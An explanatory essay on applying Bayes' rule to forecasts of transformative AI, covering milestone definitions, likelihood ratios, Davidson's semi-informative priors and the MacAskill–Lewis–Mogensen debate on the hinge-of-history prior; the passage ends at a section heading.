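# How strong is the evidence for near-term transformative AI? Priors, likelihood ratios and disagreement among forecasters

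## Bayes' rule applied to the arrival date of transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters disagree about whether and when it will arrive, and much of the disagreement is between people who follow the same news. For example, two forecasters might both put the probability of transformative AI within the next few years at 5%. Over the following year, they see the same test results, company revenues and studies of AI-assisted research, but one raises the probability to 40% and the other to 7%.

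Bayes' rule specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Applied in reverse to these two forecasts, it gives the strength that each forecaster must have assigned to the evidence. The calculation only makes sense if both forecasters mean the same event and neither switched to an easier one between the first forecast and the second. Forecasters can easily make this switch because the field has several milestones with similar names.

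### The milestones

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) gives it two definitions. The shorter one is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The longer one lists systems that would probably qualify: AI that could, without help, do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition; AI that could do the jobs making up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016, or most of its wages, at about the cost of hiring people; or AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition itself. Karnofsky conceded that neither definition strictly implies the other.

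Muehlhauser (2019) writes in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most people who meet the short definition picture something too small, like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and found that they changed much more after the industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. He adds that developments in AI might lock in such an impact well before most of it happens, much as the industrial revolution's eventual effects may have been close to guaranteed by 1810. So "by 2030" could refer to when the systems arrive or to when their effects occur, which could be decades apart. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions of "transformative AI" and finds all of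 them somewhat ambiguous.

Other milestones are defined by a system's capabilities rather than its effects on the world. Karnofsky described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. High-level machine intelligence is AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be a less restrictive term, since a system that excelled in a few important sciences might qualify.

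An "automated coder" is a much narrower milestone than transformative AI. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from a small research group called the AI Futures Project, uses the term for AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the milestone as the point at which such a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that update, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Turning this into a date for transformative AI requires a further estimate of how long after automated coding it would arrive.

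People who agree on a milestone can still disagree about what reaching it requires. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland use the same model and data, but differ on the time horizon an automated coder would need. This is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the AI completes at a stated success rate (here 80%). Kokotajlo's median is one year and Lifland's is 125 years. AI Futures Project told a reader that replacing Kokotajlo's figure with Lifland's makes the model's date 14 months later. Another reader objected that no company ever faces the choice in the milestone's definition, so nobody could settle a dispute about whether it had been reached. The project accepted this weakness but said the alternatives had seemed worse.

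These differences in definition are large enough to outweigh most evidence. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for AGI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. For people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. The blog distinguishes three milestones for AI in a field. At "adequacy", AI could make some progress with every human gone. At "parity", losing the AI would hurt more than losing the humans. At "supremacy", removing the humans would raise output. A forecaster who said 5% for supremacy last year and says 40% for adequacy this year may not have updated on any new evidence.

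### Odds, likelihood ratios and bits

Bayes' rule is simplest when written in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4, 5% is 1 to 19, and 40% is 2 to 3. Write H for the claim and E for the evidence. The usual form of the rule is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(H | E) is the probability of H once E is known. The same equation holds for "not H". Dividing one by the other cancels P(E) and leaves

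posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds of a claim H before considering the evidence E, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio, also called the Bayes factor, is P(E | H) / P(E | not H), or how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, stress that the odds are multiplied by the same factor whatever the prior odds were, which is why they treat the ratio as a measure of the evidence alone.

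The event and the prior are fixed for the two forecasters above, so their answers determine their likelihood ratios. Going from 5% to 40%, or from odds of 1 to 19 to odds of 2 to 3, takes a ratio of about 12.7. Going from 5% to 7% takes a ratio of about 1.4. The first forecaster treats the year's news as nearly thirteen times more probable in a world where transformative AI is a few years off than in one where it is not. The second thinks both worlds would have produced much the same news.

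The change in a probability is a poor measure of the strength of evidence. Skillful Reasoning's *Measuring the Strength of Evidence*, part of an online textbook, notes that even a proof can add only five percentage points for someone who is already 95% confident. The same problem arises at low probabilities. In 2016 Karnofsky was moderately confident that a thorough investigation would put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would put it at 1% or more. A likelihood ratio of 12.7 would raise a 10% prior to about 58%, but a 1% prior to only about 11%. Two people can therefore agree entirely about the evidence and still reach very different probabilities, so the choice of prior matters a lot.

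The base-2 logarithm of the ratio gives the strength of the evidence in bits. One bit doubles the odds, two bits quadruple them, and evidence against a claim has negative bits. The first forecaster's ratio is 3.7 bits and the second's is 0.5. When pieces of evidence are independent, their ratios multiply and their bits add. If a higher test score and higher revenue both come from one better model, adding their bits counts the model twice. Kass and Raftery also describe the logarithm as a difference in predictive scores. On that reading, the evidence favours whichever hypothesis gave the higher probability to what then happened.

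Several statisticians have proposed verbal labels for the strength of Bayes factors. Harold Jeffreys, who developed Bayes factors from 1935 on, devised the best-known scale, and *Interpreting Bayes Factors* lists its five categories with rounded thresholds. Kass and Raftery proposed a modified scale.

| Likelihood ratio | Bits | Jeffreys | Kass and Raftery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 3 | 0 to 1.6 | Not worth more than a bare mention | Not worth more than a bare mention |
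| 3 to 10 | 1.6 to 3.3 | Substantial | Positive |
| 10 to 20 | 3.3 to 4.3 | Strong | Positive |
| 20 to 30 | 4.3 to 4.9 | Strong | Strong |
| 30 to 100 | 4.9 to 6.6 | Very strong | Strong |
| 100 to 150 | 6.6 to 7.2 | Decisive | Strong |
| Over 150 | Over 7.2 | Decisive | Very strong |

The first forecaster's 12.7 is "strong" in one column and "positive" in the other, and the mathematics doesn't settle which word is right. Kass and Raftery call such categories a rough descriptive statement about standards of evidence in science, and they mention the forensic statistician Evett, who wanted odds of at least 1,000 before forensic evidence alone could convict anyone. A later version of Jeffreys's scale, which StatLect's *Jeffreys scale* reproduces, runs from "anecdotal" to "extreme". The labels also don't account for the stakes. Both scales class a ratio of 2.4 as not worth a mention, but it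 would raise a 5% chance of an upheaval as large as the industrial revolution to 11%, an increase most governments would want to know about.

### "Not by 2030" is many hypotheses

So far we have treated "not by 2030" as a single alternative. But a timeline is a probability distribution over dates, and "not by 2030" includes 2031, 2060, 2300 and never. We would expect different evidence today under each of these. Today's AI probably looks impressive if transformative AI arrives in 2032, and perhaps less impressive if it never arrives.

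The probability of the evidence given "not by 2030" is an average of its probability under each of these possibilities, weighted by their prior probabilities. *The philosophy of Bayes factors and the quantification of statistical evidence* (Morey, Romeijn and Rouder, 2015) illustrates the general point with a coin. The hypothesis that the coin favours heads gives no definite prediction about the number of heads until someone specifies how probable each degree of bias is.

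A made-up example with three possible arrival periods shows the effect. The evidence is a run of fast progress. For each period, the forecaster judges how probable that progress would be if transformative AI arrived then.

| Arrival of transformative AI | Prior | Probability of the evidence | Prior × probability | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 2030 | 5% | 0.6 | 0.03 | 11% |
| 2031 to 2045 | 25% | 0.4 | 0.10 | 37% |
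| Later or never | 70% | 0.2 | 0.14 | 52% |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.27, gives the posteriors. The likelihood ratio for "by 2030" compares that row with the two later rows combined. Those two rows have a total prior of 95% and their products add up to 0.24, so the probability of the evidence if transformative AI does not arrive by 2030 is 0.24 / 0.95, or about 0.25. The ratio is 0.6 / 0.25, or about 2.4.

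If the 5% prior for 2030 and all three probabilities of the evidence stay the same but the other two priors are swapped, 2031 to 2045 gets 70% and "later or never" gets 25%. The evidence becomes more probable under "not by 2030" (about 0.35), because that group now consists mostly of worlds where fast progress is fairly common. The ratio drops to 1.7 and the posterior for 2030 to about 8%. With 5% on the middle period and 90% on the last, the ratio is about 2.9 and the posterior 13%. The forecasters in these three cases have the same prior for 2030 and assign the evidence the same probability under each period, but their likelihood ratios differ because they divide the other 95% differently between the two later periods.

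With these numbers, the ratio must lie between 0.6 / 0.4 and 0.6 / 0.2, or 1.5 and 3, so a forecaster who starts at 5% can't get above about 14%, no matter how they divide the later dates. To reach 40%, a forecaster who gives the evidence a probability of 0.6 under "by 2030" would have to give it less than 0.05 on average under all the alternatives. That is a strong assumption about fast progress in AI, since we would expect to see plenty of it in a world where transformative AI comes in 2035.

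The middle row of the table gains the most, rising by 12 percentage points compared with 6 for "by 2030". The probability of arrival by 2045 rises from 30% to 48%. Someone could therefore find the evidence important and still focus mostly on the 2030s.

If the fast progress had not come, the forecaster should have updated the same priors in the other direction. The probability of not seeing it is 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 under the three periods, so the posteriors would have been about 3%, 21% and 77%. A forecaster who would raise the 5% after fast progress therefore has to be ready to lower it if that progress doesn't come.

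Statisticians disagree about how much this dependence on priors matters. Morey and colleagues accept it as long as researchers state their choices. In their example, two research teams test whether men and women have equal working memory, and each defines the alternative to equality in a different but reasonable way. From the same data, one team gets a ratio of 3.0 in favour of equality and the other gets 4.0 because, they say, the teams asked slightly different questions. Navarro (2023), in *A personal essay on Bayes factors*, is warier. She finds the ratios useful where she trusts the prior and understands the models, but her inferences went wrong every time she tried to automate them, often because of details of the priors. Forecasts of transformative AI are much closer to the cases that gave her trouble than to a memory test. The three periods cover every possibility, but the 0.6, 0.4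 and 0.2 must be estimated, and the ways of estimating them are all rough.

### The inside and the outside view

Forecasters tend to supply those numbers in one of two ways. An inside view is a forecast based on the details and causal workings of the case itself. An outside view is based on the record of similar cases and sets aside the details of the present one. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the terms. Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), an early statement of the distinction, traces over-optimistic forecasts to the habit of treating each problem as unique and predicting from plans and scenarios.

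In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman traces the distinction to a mistake of his own. In the 1970s he led a team writing a textbook for a school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After a year they had an outline and a couple of chapters, and everyone privately guessed that a full draft would take another one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his own guess, which was as optimistic as the others'. The book took eight years. Kahneman calls the outside view's accuracy in this case a fluke, and argues that it is generally useful to have a baseline prediction to adjust from.

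In Bayes' rule, the baseline is a prior and the details of the case are evidence. The record of similar cases also helps us estimate the likelihood ratio. The team took its two good chapters as a sign that it would finish soon. But teams that later gave up had presumably written good early chapters too. If so, the chapters were about as probable whether or not the team would finish soon, and the ratio was close to 1.

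A forecaster who takes the outside view of AI reasons similarly. Many technologies have had years of rapid improvement and eager investment without remaking the world, so rapid improvement in AI would not be very surprising even if transformative AI were far away. Writing about technology in general on a futurist mailing list, the economist Robin Hanson (2005) asked in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the process that would produce an innovation instead of looking up how long similar innovations took. He cited Kahneman and Lovallo's judgment that the outside view is much more likely to be realistic when both views are applied with equal skill.

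A forecaster with an inside view replies that AI differs importantly from earlier technologies, most obviously because AI can do some of the work of improving AI. If that mechanism is real, signs of it should be rare in worlds where transformative AI is distant, and the likelihood ratio is large. Kokotajlo, who dislikes the term "inside-viewy", thinks a detailed model is only appropriate after simpler questions, such as whether AGI is possible at all and whether serious experts take it seriously. He has asked those questions and believes AGI within a decade is a serious possibility. The approach is weak because it needs many guesses. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, which measures AI capabilities, criticises the AI Futures model because one parameter, which governs whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially,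 can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

The outside view also involves choice, because forecasters have to decide which cases are similar. The same question usually has several outside views, according to the Alignment Forum's entry on the terms, and some writers would drop both "inside view" and "outside view" because people now use them in too many senses. The outside view also doesn't always favour sceptics. Karnofsky counted two transitions of the relevant size in roughly the last 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300, and concluded that it would be a mistake to dismiss a third as unprecedented.

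## Starting probabilities from base rates

Karnofsky counted two transitions in roughly 10,000 years, which implies about a 0.2% chance of another per decade. Counting only the one in the last 300 years gives about 3%, more than fifteen times as high. Neither base rate accounts for how long people have been trying to build AI, which is only about 70 years.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, uses this shorter history to estimate when AGI will arrive. He defines AGI as software that can match any human at nearly every cognitive task without costing more than a person. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and has since learned only how much effort went into AI research each year and whether anyone had built AGI. This person's prior leaves out test scores, products and revenues, so a forecaster can add those afterwards as evidence.

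### Laplace's rule

Davidson starts from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's problem of estimating how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow when all you know is that it has risen on each of the last N days. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the outset. The chance of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1) / (N + 2). This equals the share of days with a sunrise if the observer had seen two extra days before the record began, one with a sunrise and one without.

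For AGI, each year counts as a trial, and every trial so far has failed. Counting from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field is usually said to have begun, there were 64 failures by the end of 2020. Laplace's rule then gives AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in the next year and a 20% chance of arriving in the 16 years to the end of 2036.

Davidson thinks this is much too high, because the rule starts from a 50% chance of success on the first trial. Someone applying it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the arbitrary choice of trial length. It falls to 83% if each trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if each lasts a month.

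### The general rule

His solution is to keep Laplace's method but choose its inputs using common sense and the record of other technologies. The four inputs are when the trials start, what counts as a trial, the probability of success on the first trial, and a number that sets how fast failures lower that probability.

Write the first-trial probability as 1/m. This is equivalent to having already seen m imaginary trials, one of which succeeded. After n real failures, there has been one success in n + m trials, so

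P(next trial succeeds) = 1 / (n + m)

The next trial therefore fails with probability (n + m − 1) / (n + m). If it does, n goes up by one, and the trial after that fails with probability (n + m) / (n + m + 1). To get the probability of k failures in a row, we multiply k fractions of this kind. Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator of the fraction just before it, leaving only the first numerator and the last denominator:

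P(no success in k more trials) = (n + m − 1) / (n + m + k − 1)

Subtracting this from 1 gives the probability of at least one success, k / (n + m + k − 1). Laplace's rule is the case m = 2, so with n = 64 and k = 16 it gives 16/81, which rounds to the 20% above.

Before any trials, when n is 0, the formula gives a chance of exactly one half that success comes within the first m − 1 trials. A first-trial probability of 1/300 therefore implies a 50% chance that AGI will take more than 299 years.

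The calculations so far assume one imaginary success, which Davidson calls a "virtual success". With v virtual successes, the chance on the next trial is 1 / (m + n/v), so failures lower the chance more when v is small. Starting from 1/100, a hundred failures lower the chance to 1/200 if v is 1, to 1/110 if v is 10, and to 1/1,100 if v is 0.1. Davidson finds the results for 10 and 0.1 unreasonable and prefers values between 0.5 and 1. In the central case, varying v within that range changes the 2036 estimate by less than one percentage point.

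### Choosing the first-trial probability

The first-trial probability matters much more. Davidson estimates it from four groups of comparable cases.

| Comparable cases | First-trial probability per year | How informative Davidson finds them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; conservative estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most informative |
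| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter reading | Weakly informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For the first row, he lists 11 successful research efforts with a median completion time of 75 years. His conservative estimate is much lower than his optimistic one because a list of successes is a biased sample. The second row is a sanity check. If scientific fields are working on ten transformative technologies and the method implies that several will arrive every decade, the method is flawed. The third row assumes that history contains two transformative developments and spreads them over past technological progress. The conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem isn't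 much like building AGI.

Davidson settles on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

### The calendar-year case in 2020 and in 2026

With m = 300, n = 64 and k = 16, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. This is Davidson's figure for calendar-year trials.

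Assuming that AGI in his sense hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failures, and the chance of AGI in the ten trials from 2027 to 2036 falls to 10/379, or 2.6%. The table repeats the calculation for other first-trial probabilities and adds the chance of AGI by the end of 2030.

| First-trial probability | By 2036, from the end of 2020 | By 2036, from the end of 2026 | By 2030, from the end of 2026 |
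| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% | 5.3% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 2.3% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.4% |

Most of the fall comes from having less time left before 2036. In the central case, the yearly chance drops only from 1/364 to 1/370, and the chance of AGI within the next 16 years stays at about 4.2%. Six years without AGI are still evidence against "AGI by 2036", with a likelihood ratio of about 0.6. The probability of seeing no AGI in those six years is about 61% if AGI arrives by 2036 and 100% if it doesn't.

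The decades of failure to build AGI are weak evidence against its arriving soon, for the same reason. For someone who began with a yearly chance of 1/300, the 64 years of failure to 2020 lowered that chance by less than a fifth. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must be relying mainly on an expectation, from before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

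The start date makes little difference either, within reason. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the probability by 2036 is 4.8% if the count starts in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, and 2.3% if it starts in 1650, when philosophers began to treat rational thought as a system of symbols. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, cuts the figure to 0.22%, but this treats a year in ancient Egypt as an attempt equal to a year in a modern laboratory. When Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the figure rises back to around 3%.

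### Counting researchers and computing power

Counting trials in calendar years doesn't account for how fast the field is growing. Davidson's second version defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. He chooses the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, would give the same forecast as the first version. A faster-growing field completes more trials each year. He estimates AI's growth at about 11% a year, based mainly on the number of published papers.

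At that rate, each year contains about two and a half times as many 1% increases as a year in a typical field. The 64 past years then count as about 159 trials and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/498, or 8%. Starting from the end of 2026, the same assumptions give a chance of about 5% by 2036.

A third version defines a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. This gives a probability of about 15% by 2036. It depends on more guesses than the other two versions, including how much computation is equivalent to a given amount of research, and whether the largest training run of 2036 will cost $100 million or $100 billion. Part of the higher probability comes from a later start date, to which Davidson gives half the weight in this version.

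Davidson combines the versions, giving an initial weight of 10% to AGI being impossible, and reduces the weight of any version that assigned a high probability to AGI arriving before 2020. His central estimate of the probability of AGI is 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the corresponding figure for 2060 as 13%. Epoch AI's explainer *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) puts the same distribution at about 6% by 2030 and 10% by around 2044.

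### Criticisms of the method

Epoch AI points out that the method depends very heavily on the first-trial probability, and therefore on a subjective choice of comparable cases. Davidson considers first-trial probabilities below 1/3,000 or above 1/50 hard to justify. But with calendar-year trials, moving from the lower value to the higher one still raises the 2036 estimate from 0.5% to 12%, a factor of more than twenty.

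The assumption that every trial has the same chance of success is also unrealistic, because it makes AGI most likely to arrive in the first year of research, when the field had barely started. Davidson tested versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements, which makes early success much less likely. When he held the chance of AGI in the first 100 years fixed, his estimate rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred, because these versions shift probability from the early decades to later ones. They make no assumption about how many achievements remain, so someone who knew that several were still missing could reach a lower estimate.

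The method is also too coarse to distinguish between similar milestones. The judgments behind the 1/300 figure would probably be the same for a slightly easier or harder definition of AGI, even though such a change in definition can move a forecaster's median by decades.

Some people think the most important evidence is how close current systems are to AGI and how quickly they are improving. Davidson deliberately leaves this out of his prior. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. Someone who thinks today's systems are close would say it makes them too low. Both objections are about the likelihood ratio that should be applied to the prior, so neither shows that 8% was a bad starting point.

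### MacAskill's much lower prior

Others think the starting probability should be many orders of magnitude lower. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during the "hinge of history" and that humanity will survive its most dangerous period if it acts wisely over the next few centuries. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argues that the hinge claim is quite unlikely to be true, at least as MacAskill formulates it.

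His version is that we are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. He suggests taking this to mean the top million, and he measures influence by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it for later.

If you know nothing that sets you apart from the rest of a population of n people, the prior probability that you are among the top m on any measure is m/n. For example, a random Scot has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland. If a hundred trillion people will ever live, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. If humanity settles a small part of the galaxy and there are a trillion trillion people to come, that chance falls to 1 in a million trillion.

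MacAskill compares this with the strength of ordinary scientific evidence. Moving from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 requires a likelihood ratio of about 10 million (11 million when calculated with odds). A randomised controlled trial with a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, gives a ratio of about 3 under reasonable assumptions. The arguments that our time is uniquely important are informal, and few outside critics have examined them in depth. He sees no reason to give them much more weight than a good trial, let alone three million times as much. The published chapter (Oxford University Press, 2022) keeps this passage. One of its footnotes mistakenly defines the Bayes factor as the posterior odds, but the argument only works with the usual definition.

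He also calls the claim "fishy". Any particular order of cards from a shuffled pack is extremely improbable, but we don't doubt a random-looking order when we see one. If the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them, because that would plausibly explain the order. Similarly, bad reasoning is a plausible explanation for people concluding that they live at the most important time in history.

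An earlier version of the argument, MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), quantifies this suspicion. Suppose people at the hinge of history would certainly have apparent evidence of it. People at other times would sometimes have such evidence too, and MacAskill gives the Reformation, the start of the industrial revolution and the two world wars as examples. If this happened in only one of the last hundred centuries, the probability of the evidence given that the claim is false is 0.01, and the likelihood ratio can't exceed 100. A ratio of 100 would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

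This is a useful way to estimate a ratio, but the answer depends on how specifically we describe the evidence. Many generations have had "some reason to think their time was special", but far fewer have seen the world economy grow by several per cent a year. A more specific description of what we observe could therefore support a ratio well above 100.

### What the hinge argument implies for AI

MacAskill's claim is different from the claim that transformative AI will arrive soon. Transformative AI could arrive in 2035 and be as important as the industrial revolution without making anyone alive today one of the million most influential people ever. The most influential people might live centuries later, when people know more. MacAskill separately argues that we should expect this, because people today are better placed to do good than people in 1600 were, largely because of scientific and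 moral progress, and that progress should continue.

The two claims are linked by a simple inequality:

P(hinge) ≥ P(hinge | transformative AI soon) × P(transformative AI soon)

Someone who gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving soon, and thinks its arrival would have a 50% chance of putting us among the most influential people ever, must give the hinge claim at least a 10% chance. If the hinge claim deserves only a one-in-a-million chance, at least one of those two numbers must be tiny. This argument most affects people who think the first superintelligent AI would determine the whole future, and they are the people MacAskill has in mind. A forecaster who expects AI only to rival the industrial revolution can accept his prior without changing their forecast.

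### Lewis's objections and MacAskill's replies

Gregory Lewis, a frequent forecaster, challenged these numbers in an online discussion before the chapter was published. He first objected to the prior, for which the chapter mentions both 1 in 100 million and 1 in a million trillion, ten orders of magnitude apart. If the prior is that uncertain, it is hard to see how anyone could update on it and be confident that the final probability is closer to 0.1% than to 10%.

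Lewis also asked what MacAskill's final probability was. Taken at face value, a prior of 1 in 100 million and a likelihood ratio of no more than 100 give at most 1 in a million. MacAskill replied that his answer was closer to 0.1%. He had earlier given a range of 0.1% to 1%, which he called very made-up and very unstable. Getting from 1 in 100 million to even 0.1% takes a likelihood ratio of about 100,000. If the arguments about particular risks contribute a factor of less than 100, other considerations must contribute a factor of more than 1,000.

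MacAskill accepted this and said the rest came from our living very early in history, on a single planet, and at a time of unusually fast economic growth. The chapter says that living on a single planet should cause a major update. It also argues that today's growth can't last, because even 2% a year for 10,000 years would produce 10^19 times today's economy for every atom in the galaxy. Lewis answered that these considerations are also informal and have their own caveats, and asked why informal arguments about AI couldn't supply the rest if these can supply a factor of 1,000 or more.

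He also thought few people could judge a likelihood ratio above 100 to within an order of magnitude, unless it came from something they observed directly. If a prior gave one chance in millions to something that turned out to be true, he thought it should lose most of its credibility to any rival prior that did better. He pointed out that reasoning from the number of people who might live in the distant future would also have let people nearly rule out a human extinction risk from nuclear winter before any scientist had studied the climate, even though such an estimate shouldn't settle a question about soot in the atmosphere.

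MacAskill agreed that it is more reasonable to start from an overall judgment and treat the base rate as a reason to lower it than to start from the base rate, and he made small edits to the chapter. He didn't accept that the argument was a bait-and-switch. He argued that some conclusions follow only once we appreciate how improbable our position is. Another participant suggested that most of the remaining 0.1% should come from the possibility that this way of setting the prior is wrong.

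Lewis has the stronger argument about the numbers. MacAskill himself closes most of the gap with considerations that no trial has tested, although the comparison with a clinical trial makes it look impossible to close. We should still be suspicious of reasoning that puts us at the centre of history, but that doesn't establish a figure like 10 million.

### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects to MacAskill's version of the claim. It assumes that humanity will survive and spread through the galaxy, whereas Parfit thought our time is the hinge because survival is in doubt. If we knew that MacAskill's version was true, we would have no reason to worry about extinction this century, which is the opposite of what Parfit meant.

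The prior is much higher once we allow for uncertainty about survival. Let N be the number of people still to come, in millions, including those alive now. Mogensen shows that the correct prior is the expected value of 1/N, which can be much higher than one divided by the expected value of N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. If it is, the chance of being among the top million is about 1 in 7,700, so this possibility alone adds about 1 in 77,000 to the prior. That is thirteen orders of magnitude above 1 in a million trillion. Getting from there to 10% takes a likelihood ratio of about 8,600, which is large but not absurd.

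MacAskill had partly anticipated this. In March 2020 he added a correction to *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, explaining that the prior is 1/n conditional on civilisation lasting n centuries, and that he means to discuss the combined claim that we are at the hinge and have an enormous future ahead. This makes his prior consistent, but less relevant to people whose main concern is that there may be no such future.

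Counting only the people who have lived so far doesn't justify the very low prior either. There have been at least 100 billion of them, so the prior chance of being among the million most influential is at most 1 in 100,000. But Mogensen notes that MacAskill already believes we are more influential than any earlier generation, so he has accepted one improbable claim of this kind.

### Karnofsky on the burden of proof

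Transformative AI this century strikes many people as such a wild idea that the case for it had better be very good. Karnofsky shared this reaction at first, and he sees arguments like MacAskill's as a way of spelling it out. By transformative AI, he mainly means AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

He first makes the sceptic's case. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries. If the future is as long as the past, the prior that this century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, and if civilisation lasts for billions of years, it is below 1 in 10 million. He replies that this is visibly not an average century. Civilisation is about 10,000 years old and has already built computers and explored the solar system. He thinks it reasonable to give it a 10% chance of launching a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation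 within the next 100 centuries, or about 1 in 1,000 for each century.

Karnofsky gives this century a 15% to 30% chance of being the most important, and he accepts that this is still roughly 100 times the starting probability. To reach that range, the evidence must multiply the starting odds by about 180 to 430. He gives further reasons to think the century is unusual, such as that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history.

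The gap is much smaller for arrival dates. Karnofsky puts transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Davidson's figures are 8%, 13% and 20%, so the implied likelihood ratios are about 1.3, 6.7 and 8. The true ratios are probably a little lower, because AGI in Davidson's sense would include the science-automating AI that Karnofsky is forecasting, and that AI could arrive before AGI. Karnofsky concludes that there is no enormous burden of proof, but accepts that two centuries of steady growth at a few per cent a year are a reason to be especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier, which are the ones most at issue now.

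### How much evidence each prior requires

The table shows the likelihood ratios needed to move from each of four priors to a 10% probability and to even odds. The examples are about different claims, so the rows are not estimates of the same probability.

| Prior | Example | Ratio to reach 10% | Ratio to reach even odds | Bits to reach even odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 million | Being among the million most influential of 100 trillion people | 11 million | 100 million | 26.6 |
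| 1% | AGI by 2030, calendar-year trials, from the end of 2026 | 11 | 99 | 6.6 |
| 8% | AGI by 2036, Davidson's central estimate in 2021 | 1.3 | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| 20% | AGI by 2100, Davidson's central estimate in 2021 | Already above 10% | 4 | 2.0 |

Anyone using this table has to know which evidence the prior already includes. Much of the dispute between Lewis and MacAskill was about this. If the prior is 1 in 100 million, and living early in history, on one planet and at a time of fast growth is worth a likelihood ratio of 100,000, the result is 0.1%. Most people who worry about AI take those background facts for granted, so their prior is 0.1%, and the arguments about AI need a ratio of only about 110 to reach 10%. MacAskill's larger figure of about 10 million is the ratio for the background facts and the arguments about AI together, so both routes end at the same probability. It would be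 a mistake to start from 1 in 100 million and require the arguments about AI alone to supply the whole ratio, or to start from 0.1% and count the background facts again.

Forecasters can easily make the same mistake with Davidson's priors. His estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 8% when he switched from calendar years to researcher-years, so the fast growth of AI research has already roughly doubled the odds. A forecaster who starts from 8% and doubles the odds again because "more people are working on AI than ever" counts that growth twice and ends up at about 15%.

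Davidson's 8% also dates from the end of 2020, so it doesn't account for the six years since. If those years end without AGI, the likelihood ratio of about 0.6 from the calendar-year case lowers it to roughly 5%, and raising that to even odds for 2036 takes a likelihood ratio of about 19. Test results and revenues from those years can count towards the 19 because Davidson left them out. Growth in researchers and computing power can count only where it has been faster than he assumed.

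## Ways of putting a number on the strength of evidence

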